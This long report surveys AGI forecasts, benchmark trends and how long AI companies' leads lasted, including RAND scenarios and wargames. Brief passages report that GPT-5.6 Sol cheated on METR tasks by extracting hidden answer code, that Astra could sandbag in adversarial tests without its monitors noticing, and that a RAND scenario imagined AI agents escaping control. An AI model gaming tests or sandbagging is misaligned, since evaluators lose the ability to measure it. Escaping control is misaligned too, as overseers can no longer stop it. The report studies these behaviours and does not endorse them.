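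This record does not show whose date for AGI is more likely to be right. Respondents who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected this later. Someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think AGI is decades away if they doubt that the benchmarks measure much of what AGI requires.

### AI 2027 and its grades

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research. In 2027 its systems go from automating all coding to superintelligence. The story has two endings that start from roughly the same premises, and they wrote the more hopeful one second. To prepare, they ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people.

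AI 2027 is set in that year because its writers considered it the single most likely one for AGI, though their median dates were later. The most likely year and the median can differ a lot. If someone gives 2027 a 15% chance and spreads the remaining 85% evenly over the following thirty years, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is still an 85% chance that AGI comes later.

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the story's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. That figure is an average across categories of prediction. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, but the graders thought this gave too much weight to computing power, the subject of seven of them.

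On the same test of software repairs that the AI Digest used, the story predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of the one predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. Progress on time horizons matched a central run of the forecasting model behind the story, but was only 66% as fast as on the published graph, which contained an error.

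At 65% of the predicted pace, the jump to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project expects growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moves the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This extrapolation assumes that the scenario is right except for its speed. The 2025 predictions cover the period before AI takes over AI research, so even if all of them had been correct, they would not have shown whether the feedback loop is strong enough to produce an intelligence explosion.

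The story overstated the leading company's head start, which affects how much of an advantage the first holder of AGI could have. In the story, OpenBrain's rivals were three to nine months behind, but the graders put the actual lead among the top American companies at zero to two months. A reader doubted that any company was ahead overall, since each led in different areas. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a forum review of Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecasts, marks his expectation of a lasting American advantage as wrong because Chinese models are only about three to six months behind. It leaves his forecast of AGI by 2027 open.

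### What people expect after AGI

Forecasts about the aftermath are harder to score, because most of them concern events that have not happened. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts expected human-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050 and superintelligence within another 30 years. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the time from automated coding to superintelligence is about one year, and Lifland's is about two. A six-month lead would matter far more if the transition to superintelligence took one year than if it took 30.

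Müller and Bostrom's experts estimated about a one-in-three chance that the development would be "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 38% to 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Three-quarters of the AI Digest's respondents gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. Many respondents in these surveys are therefore optimistic on balance but still see a substantial risk of catastrophe.

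The Forecasting Research Institute uses a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver to ask how large AI's effects will be. On average, its experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would rank at level 8, alongside electricity. They gave 24% to level 9, which includes agriculture, and 11% to level 10, which includes the rise of humans. That leaves about 30% for level 7 or below, which includes credit cards. Among people who answered twice, nine months apart, the average expected level rose by 0.2 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters.

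The format of a question can also distort the answers. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …*, objects to a question that offered slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 but no "none of these". Someone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described had to choose it anyway. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after critics found that it had also misinterpreted the answers to this question. Panelists had predicted how the panel would later judge events, but the report treated their answers as the probabilities of the events themselves. If every panelist were sure that progress would be moderate but expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, such a report would wrongly show a 20% chance of rapid progress.

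It is more informative to ask forecasters what would follow from a particular piece of evidence. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study of this kind with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would speed up, and how that would affect society, under several hypothetical conditions. Such forecasts can show whether people disagree about what AI will be able to do or about what would follow. The pilot is too small to establish what experts or superforecasters think in general.

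### Eight outcomes for world politics

Scenario writers usually don't attach probabilities to their stories. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report, chose extreme outcomes that would matter greatly if they happened, even if they were unlikely. They reviewed earlier work, drafted scenarios and revised them after interviewing 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers. Their AGI can do any intellectual task that humans can do. The scenarios differ in how many actors develop it and who gains power:

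| Who gains | Several actors develop AGI | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | A coalition of democracies leads | The New '90s, with American leadership |
| America's adversaries | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage, with Chinese dominance |
| Neither | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Nobody, because development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing, in which war breaks out |

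In the Cold War 2 scenario, the United States and China end up with roughly equal AGI. This counts as a gain for America's adversaries because the United States loses its clear economic and military edge. In the first scenario, several countries develop AGI, and the United States pulls ahead because its firms and agencies adopt the technology quickly and its allies help keep chips from rivals. Pavel and colleagues say it is unclear whether technical leadership would bring such an advantage, since a fast follower might get the same benefits.

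They also considered an outcome in which the United States and its adversaries both gain power over the rest of the world, but included it in the first two rows because such gains tend to favour one side. As a result, the scenarios give little attention to the possibility that the strongest rivals catch up with each other while weaker countries cannot. They acknowledge that their interviewees, most of them AI experts, may have had blind spots that carried over into the scenarios.

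RAND's eight scenarios also assume that AGI is possible and will be transformative. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* includes a plateau in which AI remains useful but narrow. A government that prepared only for RAND's scenarios would have no plan for a plateau, in which heavy spending on a race to AGI would bring much less than its supporters had promised.

### Officials in a simulated crisis

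RAND's "Day After" exercises are two-hour simulations of a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. Ten to sixteen participants usually play the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. A facilitator presents the crisis, the group debates what to recommend, and then new information arrives that usually makes the situation worse. Rich Girven, who works on the project, describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction. He counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in the project's first year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

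*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of an exercise about a race to AGI. The players first learned that China was spending $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have crossed the threshold and asked the government for support. The players had to judge whether either technical claim was credible before they could decide what to do. Those who believed that whoever reached AGI first would gain a lasting advantage wanted to act quickly, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

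*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which a similar problem arose. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Players wanted to prepare for a confrontation with China, possibly over Taiwan, if it was behind the attack, but wanted its help to lock down networks if an AI system had escaped human control. They could not do both, so they looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

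In the second round, the facilitator confirms that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. Real officials might get that confirmation too late or never. The exercise shows what people decide when they accept that AI agents have spread around the world and taken over factories, but it cannot test whether agents could do this, because RAND wrote it into the story. About a third of the 50 players were current or former government officials and most of the rest were analysts, so the discussions may differ from those in a real crisis meeting.

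Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, ran a third scenario ten times with 119 participants. In it, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, and a pandemic follows while states and other groups race to get similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether AI had changed the threat fundamentally or only made existing dangers worse, and about whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them. They most wanted better outbreak monitoring, which would be useful whichever side was right.

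### Racing to AGI in a game

In the game Intelligence Rising, players compete to build advanced AI instead of reacting to it. A typical game lasts four to five hours and has four teams representing governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

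The game often ended with several "winners" because teams reached the most advanced AI at the same time. Teams regularly spied on each other and stole model weights or secret algorithms. Companies told governments that they cared about safety but often neglected it internally, and they usually sided with their home country. The losing bloc often attacked to stop the other from deploying its AI. Disrupting the supply of chips slowed progress but didn't stop it.

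Teams generally cooperated only after a government stepped in, for example by nationalising companies or forming a partnership with them. Even then, players found it hard to trust one another and often cheated. Good outcomes almost always required competitors to coordinate. Over the four years, the facilitators became more worried that a race could lead to war between the United States and China. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially under an agreement that guaranteed Western countries' autonomy.

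These patterns come from the three lead facilitators' answers to an independent interviewer's structured questions, so they depend partly on what the facilitators remembered and found striking. The designers made the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and their rules determine how quickly research advances and how easily one team can steal from another. If they made theft harder or let a small lead compound, the same players might produce a single winner much more often.

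## Can the threshold be seen in measurements of AI systems?

Tests measure existing AI systems, whereas surveys and games record what people expect of future ones. A trend in test results might be a sign that AGI is near, and a particular score might show that it has arrived. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which had record scores on several tests, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought AGI was here. The organisation that runs the most quoted of those tests declined to call Astra an AGI.

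### What trends predict

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its training loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.1. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, by about 11% for each tenfold increase. Developers can therefore forecast a large model's loss from the losses of smaller ones. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI recently published how its models' perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, has improved over time, and proposed using perplexity to pace AI development.

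Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do, because it averages over every kind of text. A model could learn to add long numbers with hardly any change in its loss. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. Versions of GPT-3, for example, could barely add three-digit numbers until they had about 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues called these abilities emergent, because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. If general intelligence were emergent in this way, it could arrive without warning.

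Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from the scoring. A test that gives credit only for a perfect answer hides partial progress. When they gave credit for getting close, the same models improved smoothly.

For example, if a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, and the chances are independent, a system that is 90% reliable per step completes the task 12% of the time (0.9^20). A system that is 99% reliable per step completes it 82% of the time.

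| Reliability per step | Success on 20 steps | Success on 200 steps | Longest task with even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | Almost never | About 7 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 13% | About 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% | About 690 steps |

A rise of nine percentage points in the reliability of each step would look like a change from useless to useful if people measured only finished tasks, and both measurements would be accurate. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a jump can be predictable if people measure the right thing beforehand, but a company that wants to replace a worker still needs a system that can do the whole job.

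In practice, a model's errors are not independent. Akshit Sinha and colleagues found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that models make more mistakes when the text they are working from contains their earlier mistakes, and that models which reason before answering largely avoid this. A system that finds and repairs its errors can do better than the table suggests. A new training method that teaches models to do this could therefore let them finish longer tasks, with no earlier sign of the change in the trend for single steps.

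Attempts to predict a model's task results from its loss have had mixed success. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined published data and found that task results closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

METR's time horizon tracks finished tasks directly, and until recently it had doubled about every four months. In November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than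 at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A trend in coding may thus predict coding fairly well but provide little evidence about how well models can choose a research direction, which an AGI would also have to do.

### A steady index and a sudden jump

The Epoch Capabilities Index stayed close to its trend in 2026. Epoch AI gave GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 on its September 2026 page about that model. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of 14 points a year since September 2024.

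In the same year, scores on the ARC-AGI-3 test rose sharply. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The test gives a system simple turn-based games without instructions, so it has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Ordinary people can solve all the games. At the launch in March 2026, every leading AI model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The best score was 0.37%, or 0.50% after ARC Prize revised its paper in April. In September, Astra scored 62.7% on the standard version of the test.

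Part of such a jump can come from the scoring formula. Each level's score is the number of actions a person needed divided by the number the AI needed, with the result squared and capped at 1. An AI that needs ten times as many actions as the person scores 1%, one that needs twice as many scores 25%, and one that needs a quarter more scores 64%. Steady gains in efficiency would therefore look sudden near the top of the scale. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a pattern closer to all or nothing, in which a leading model usually needs about as few actions as a person once it understands how a game works. If so, most of the improvement came from understanding more games, not from the squaring.

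The jump and the steady index are compatible. Epoch's method gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty, and a model's expected score on a test rises along an S-shaped curve as its ability passes the test's difficulty. Suppose a model 5 points below a test's difficulty scores 18% and one 5 points above it scores 82%. With the best models' ability rising 16 points a year, the best score would climb from 18% to 82% in less than eight months, then level off as it neared 100%. With many tests of different difficulty, some are always in the steep part of their curves, so the index keeps rising at an even pace.

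An index is therefore better than a single test for measuring how fast AI is improving, but no score on it corresponds to AGI. A single test can show a clear threshold, but one that may apply only to the kind of game it uses. ARC Prize itself notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

A high index score does not guarantee good work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

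Different indexes can also give conflicting results for the same model. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave Astra 61 on its Intelligence Index, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra invented far fewer false answers than Sol but did worse on some other tests, including scientific programming and customer support for a bank. It also scored roughly 80 Elo points lower on a test of economically valuable tasks. If these points work as in chess, Sol would be expected to win about 61% of direct comparisons. Artificial Analysis replaced the index with a harder version the next day.

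### The same model with different results

On the day it published Astra's score of 62.7%, ARC Prize also tested the model with a different harness, the software that controls what a model can remember and which tools it can use. The score rose to 99.9%. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's features to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to condense long histories.

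Memory made more difference than the amount of reasoning. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". With the standard harness it scored 62.7% at the highest setting, and it did better with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). Earlier models show similar gaps:

| Model | Standard harness | Other harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
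| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Every level cleared (Nvidia's harness) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% (Provider Adapter) |

News reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the two columns. The Next Web made the same comparison but later corrected it, giving 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair one.

Some harnesses contain the answer to the test. In an experiment with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-made harness and scored 97.1% on a familiar game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, therefore rules out software built for the benchmark. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, if developers report them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The 99.9% score is legitimate under that rule.

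The score with the standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to pass with that harness. But the people in ARC Prize's tests could remember what they had just tried, so the score with the adapter is fairer for comparing models with humans. That score is also closer to what a first holder could do, since a company would run its AGI with the best software it had.

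METR had a different problem when it measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but METR (2026) also published the results of two other ways of counting:

- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours
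- 71 hours if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

At one doubling every four months, the difference between the first and last figures equals about a year and a half of progress. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Its test suite also had few tasks long enough to tell such models apart. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

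METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on other test results and partly on the long-term trend. That was reasonable, given how unreliable the measurement was. But if a model really did leap ahead, evaluators who relied on the trend would be inclined to dismiss the first sign of it.

Models may also score below their actual ability. Business Standard reports that OpenAI found Astra could sometimes underperform on purpose in adversarial tests without its monitors detecting it. A system that did this during an evaluation could conceal that it had passed a threshold.

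### The claim that Astra was AGI

Speaking for himself, Brockman said of AGI, "I think we're there", Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. Brockman said people had expected a well-defined moment, which had not come. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and thought later observers might pick Astra as the model that marked its arrival. Altman had just called the term poorly defined, and OpenAI's launch materials did not formally claim AGI.

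An earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had made AGI a contractual trigger, so both companies had reason to care exactly when it arrived. Asked whether OpenAI was now declaring AGI, Brockman said the term no longer had that role and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that AGI had become a marketing term, which OpenAI could use to its advantage with no downside.

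The evidence for the claim was strongest in mathematics, hacking and unfamiliar games, and weaker for the work that OpenAI's charter uses to define AGI. Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks in one test of computer use, 59.3% in a test of professional work and 41.4% in a test of automating business processes. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, a benchmark of economically valuable work. The company also changed five figures in its published announcement. The figure given for Astra's rate of false answers went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%.

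Mike Knoop, another co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", though the foundation considers Astra a clear step up in ability. The psychologist Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was impressed that Astra built explicit models of the games it played, but said the main question was how robust this ability was. He expected Astra to struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world. The AGI Society, a research association, compared Astra's results with tests researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game. It found no generally accepted test for AGI, and nobody had tried several of the proposed ones on Astra.

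People who say AGI has arrived have disagreed by years about when. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford wrote in 2023 that AGI was already here, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do, as Musser recounts. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2026, and again after Astra's launch, that AGI had effectively arrived. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks today's models don't qualify, because a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet to learn.

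In November, the business professor Ethan Mollick called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He used a limited definition, which requires an AI to match most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. To test the model, he asked it to find an open question in his own field and write a paper about it. It found that new company registrations in Colorado rose by about 17% after the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. Mollick thought the research design was clever and the result close to a real contribution. But the paper ran to 182 pages because the model responded to every criticism by adding another analysis and never cut anything. It also didn't preregister the study, though he had asked it to.

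On 20 November the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Two days later Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had arrived, without saying which model he meant. LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) said that "the threshold has clearly been crossed", but added that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the first ideas. These claims did not settle whether the threshold had been crossed, because the people making them had different thresholds in mind.

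### Does it matter whether anyone can see it?

In *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such disputes have little practical importance. If a company declared that it had built AGI, businesses still wouldn't know how to plan, and governments still wouldn't know which safety measures to adopt. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do, and they see no level of capability at which large effects suddenly begin.

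The months after Astra's launch mostly fit their account. The announcement changed little, and the model's test scores were a poor guide to how well it did ordinary work. But a few months is too short a time to tell a slow transformation from one that has barely started.

Their argument is weakest for AI research itself. A hospital has to retrain staff, satisfy regulators and replace equipment before it can make full use of a new system. An AI company can start using its own model the day it finishes training, and its staff already know how to work with it. A modest gain in ability could therefore have large effects if it made the feedback loop in AI research self-sustaining, even before anyone outside the company adopted the system. A system might reach that threshold before it could run a business or drive a car.

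Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that research also includes work that is slow and hard to automate. METR's finding that models design useless evaluations supports this answer, since designing good evaluations is part of AI research. The objection also doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that there will be no visible milestone, since such a loop could begin without any obvious acceleration.

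### Progress inside a company

Within days of Brockman's remarks, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The company said the proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra, and that it had used Astra to write the proof in a form a computer could check. So while people were debating whether Astra was AGI, OpenAI already had a stronger system that nobody outside the company could test, and the public learned about it because OpenAI chose to announce a result.

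The proof did not establish that the internal model was AGI, since a system can excel at mathematics and be poor at other work. Independent mathematicians also still had to examine the proof. But the case shows how a company could cross the threshold without outsiders knowing. It would train a model, use it internally, and publish nothing until it had a commercial or scientific reason to, while outsiders kept testing the weaker model it sold.

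METR got an unusually close look at such a gap when Anthropic let it study the company's internal data for 11 weeks. It found three unreleased models, known as Models 2, 3 and 4, that were better than anything available to the public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores on its own version of Epoch's index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that this acceleration is clear only when the internal models are included. Someone who looked only at released models could still believe that progress was roughly on trend.

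Anthropic had set itself a much more precise threshold than AGI: the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August it said it had not reached that point. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess for October was a speed-up by a factor of about two, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the company had already crossed the threshold. But the range extends well below and well above two, so it cannot settle the question, even for people with access to the data.

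Everyone else has less evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Readers can see the conclusions but have to trust METR's judgment about them. METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar limit, because OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information.

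In November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, a version of Model 3, which had finished training by September. Thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that an early version tested by METR was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. By then Model 4 had also finished training. A rival or government that judged Anthropic by its public models would therefore have underestimated what the company's models could do.

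## How long leads have lasted and what their holders did

In early 2023 Anthropic told potential investors that whoever trained the best AI models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later, according to a pitch that TechCrunch obtained. Anthropic wanted to raise $5 billion over two years. It planned to spend a billion dollars on a model called "Claude-next" that would be ten times more powerful than any then in existence, according to AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023).

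Anthropic had a financial reason to make this prediction, since investors have good reason to invest now if the race will soon be over. But the two years it named have nearly passed, so people can compare the prediction with what happened. No leader in those years had an undisputed AGI, so the comparison is about leads in weaker AI.

### Who has been ahead

For about a year after its release in March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index. The lead then changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. After GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 held the lead longest, for a little over three months (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

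These figures are for models rather than companies, and in eight of the 17 changes of lead, OpenAI replaced one of its own models. By the release dates Epoch AI lists, OpenAI was ahead for all but 39 days between September 2024 and June 2026. Google led twice in that period, for 16 days and for 23 days. Anthropic took the lead with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and OpenAI regained it twelve weeks later with GPT-6 Astra. PYMNTS reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index in November.

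Some of these changes are too small to be certain. Epoch scored Fable 5 at 162.5 and the model it overtook at 161.7, but their 90% ranges, about 159 to 166 and 159 to 165, overlap almost entirely.

A company that stays on top for seven months doesn't necessarily have a seven-month lead, because it may release several better models in that time. Epoch's scores show how long rivals took to match some of OpenAI's models:

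| OpenAI model | Released | First rival model to match its score | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | 11.5 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.4 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 7.1 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.4 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.1 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 months |

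o3's lead was probably shorter than seven months. After twelve weeks, Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came within 0.2 points of o3's score, a difference far smaller than the margin of error.

Release dates also don't show when a company first had a model. Anthropic held back a stronger model, Mythos, from February to June 2026. OpenAI led the index during those months, but Anthropic may already have had the better model. OpenAI may also have had unreleased models, so nobody outside the two companies can say which was ahead.

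Chinese companies have been further behind. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. It scored slightly higher than GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier. In 2025 Epoch AI found that even the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. So a company that stopped improving its models would soon offer little that customers couldn't get elsewhere.

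Anthropic's prediction has not come true for any single company. OpenAI led for most of 2025, but Google passed it that November and Anthropic did the following June. The prediction looks more accurate if it refers to a small group of companies, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google produced every model that has led the index since GPT-4. But rivals that trail by five months can still catch up. The prediction concerned models that come after 2026, so it could still prove right.

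### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

The most striking recent lead was in one skill, hacking. In March 2026 a data leak revealed that Anthropic was testing a model called Mythos. A leaked draft announcement described it as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", according to Fortune (2026). The draft also said a wave of similar models would follow, so Anthropic did not expect to keep its lead for long.

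The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Mythos* that Mythos could find previously unknown flaws in essentially all important software, including every major operating system and browser. Anyone with a list of these flaws could break into many computers before their owners could defend them. Anthropic did not offer the model to the public. It gave a preview version to selected companies, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix the flaws in their own software.

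Thezvi writes that Anthropic could in theory have used the flaws itself, and that it is rare for anyone to refuse so much power. He admits that he is taking Anthropic's word for what Mythos could do. He trusts it because the company had publicly demonstrated many of the flaws and the world's largest technology and security firms had agreed to take part, which they would have been unlikely to do if Anthropic were bluffing.

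Later evidence supports him. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before Mythos. This suggests that defenders made good use of their early access. But a disclosed flaw is dangerous until every user has installed the fix, and other AI systems may have found some of the June flaws.

Rivals responded quickly. On 23 April OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which completed a simulated attack that the British government's AI Security Institute had used to test Mythos Preview, though this one test did not show that the two models were equally good at finding unknown flaws. But by September OpenAI was claiming that Astra was the best model available for cybersecurity, and in November its specialised model GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser.

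Anthropic's lead in general ability was smaller than its lead in hacking. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, Mythos scored well above the trend of the company's earlier models. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculated that this score moved Anthropic from well behind OpenAI to narrowly ahead. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether the calculation meant anything. Thezvi thought it did, but still saw a real acceleration at Anthropic. If Naam is right, a company can have a large lead in a dangerous skill with only a narrow lead overall.

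Mythos is the closest thing so far to the "wonder weapon" that Mitre asked senators to imagine, and Anthropic used it for defence. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of what a government would do with the same advantage. Anthropic is a company under American law. If it had used Mythos to break into other people's computers, its staff would have committed crimes and its customers would have left. An intelligence agency can often exploit software flaws legally. At the time, the American government was trying to stop using Anthropic's products, and thezvi worried that it might instead take over Mythos for attacks.

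### Selling, restricting and withholding

Companies have mostly used their leads to make money by selling access to their best models, but they have kept the most dangerous abilities for customers they trust. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to security customers it has approved, and it gave a limited number of organisations access to Astra before its ordinary subscribers, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath*. Anthropic refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control.

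A company can also harm competitors by denying them access to its models. After the rocket company SpaceX, which also owns xAI, bought the coding-software company Cursor, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. The threat was limited because Cursor could use models from other companies that were nearly as good. If OpenAI had been the only company with an AGI, losing access might have put Cursor out of business. A first holder that cut off access could ruin whole industries, or do great harm to a country that depended on its system.

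Leaders have also held models back. Anthropic had a chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, but chose not to release it then because it did not want to start a race. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that waiting had "real commercial consequences". It delayed the race only briefly, until ChatGPT came out.

Anthropic held Mythos back for four months, Amodei said in October when he defended the company's record (Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*). In late May only a select group of users had it, though Anthropic was promising all customers models of the same class "in the coming weeks", according to Fortune (2026). Amodei estimated that the wait had lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Nobody outside Anthropic can check how large that lead was, but judging by the figures for other models, four months could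 have used up all of it.

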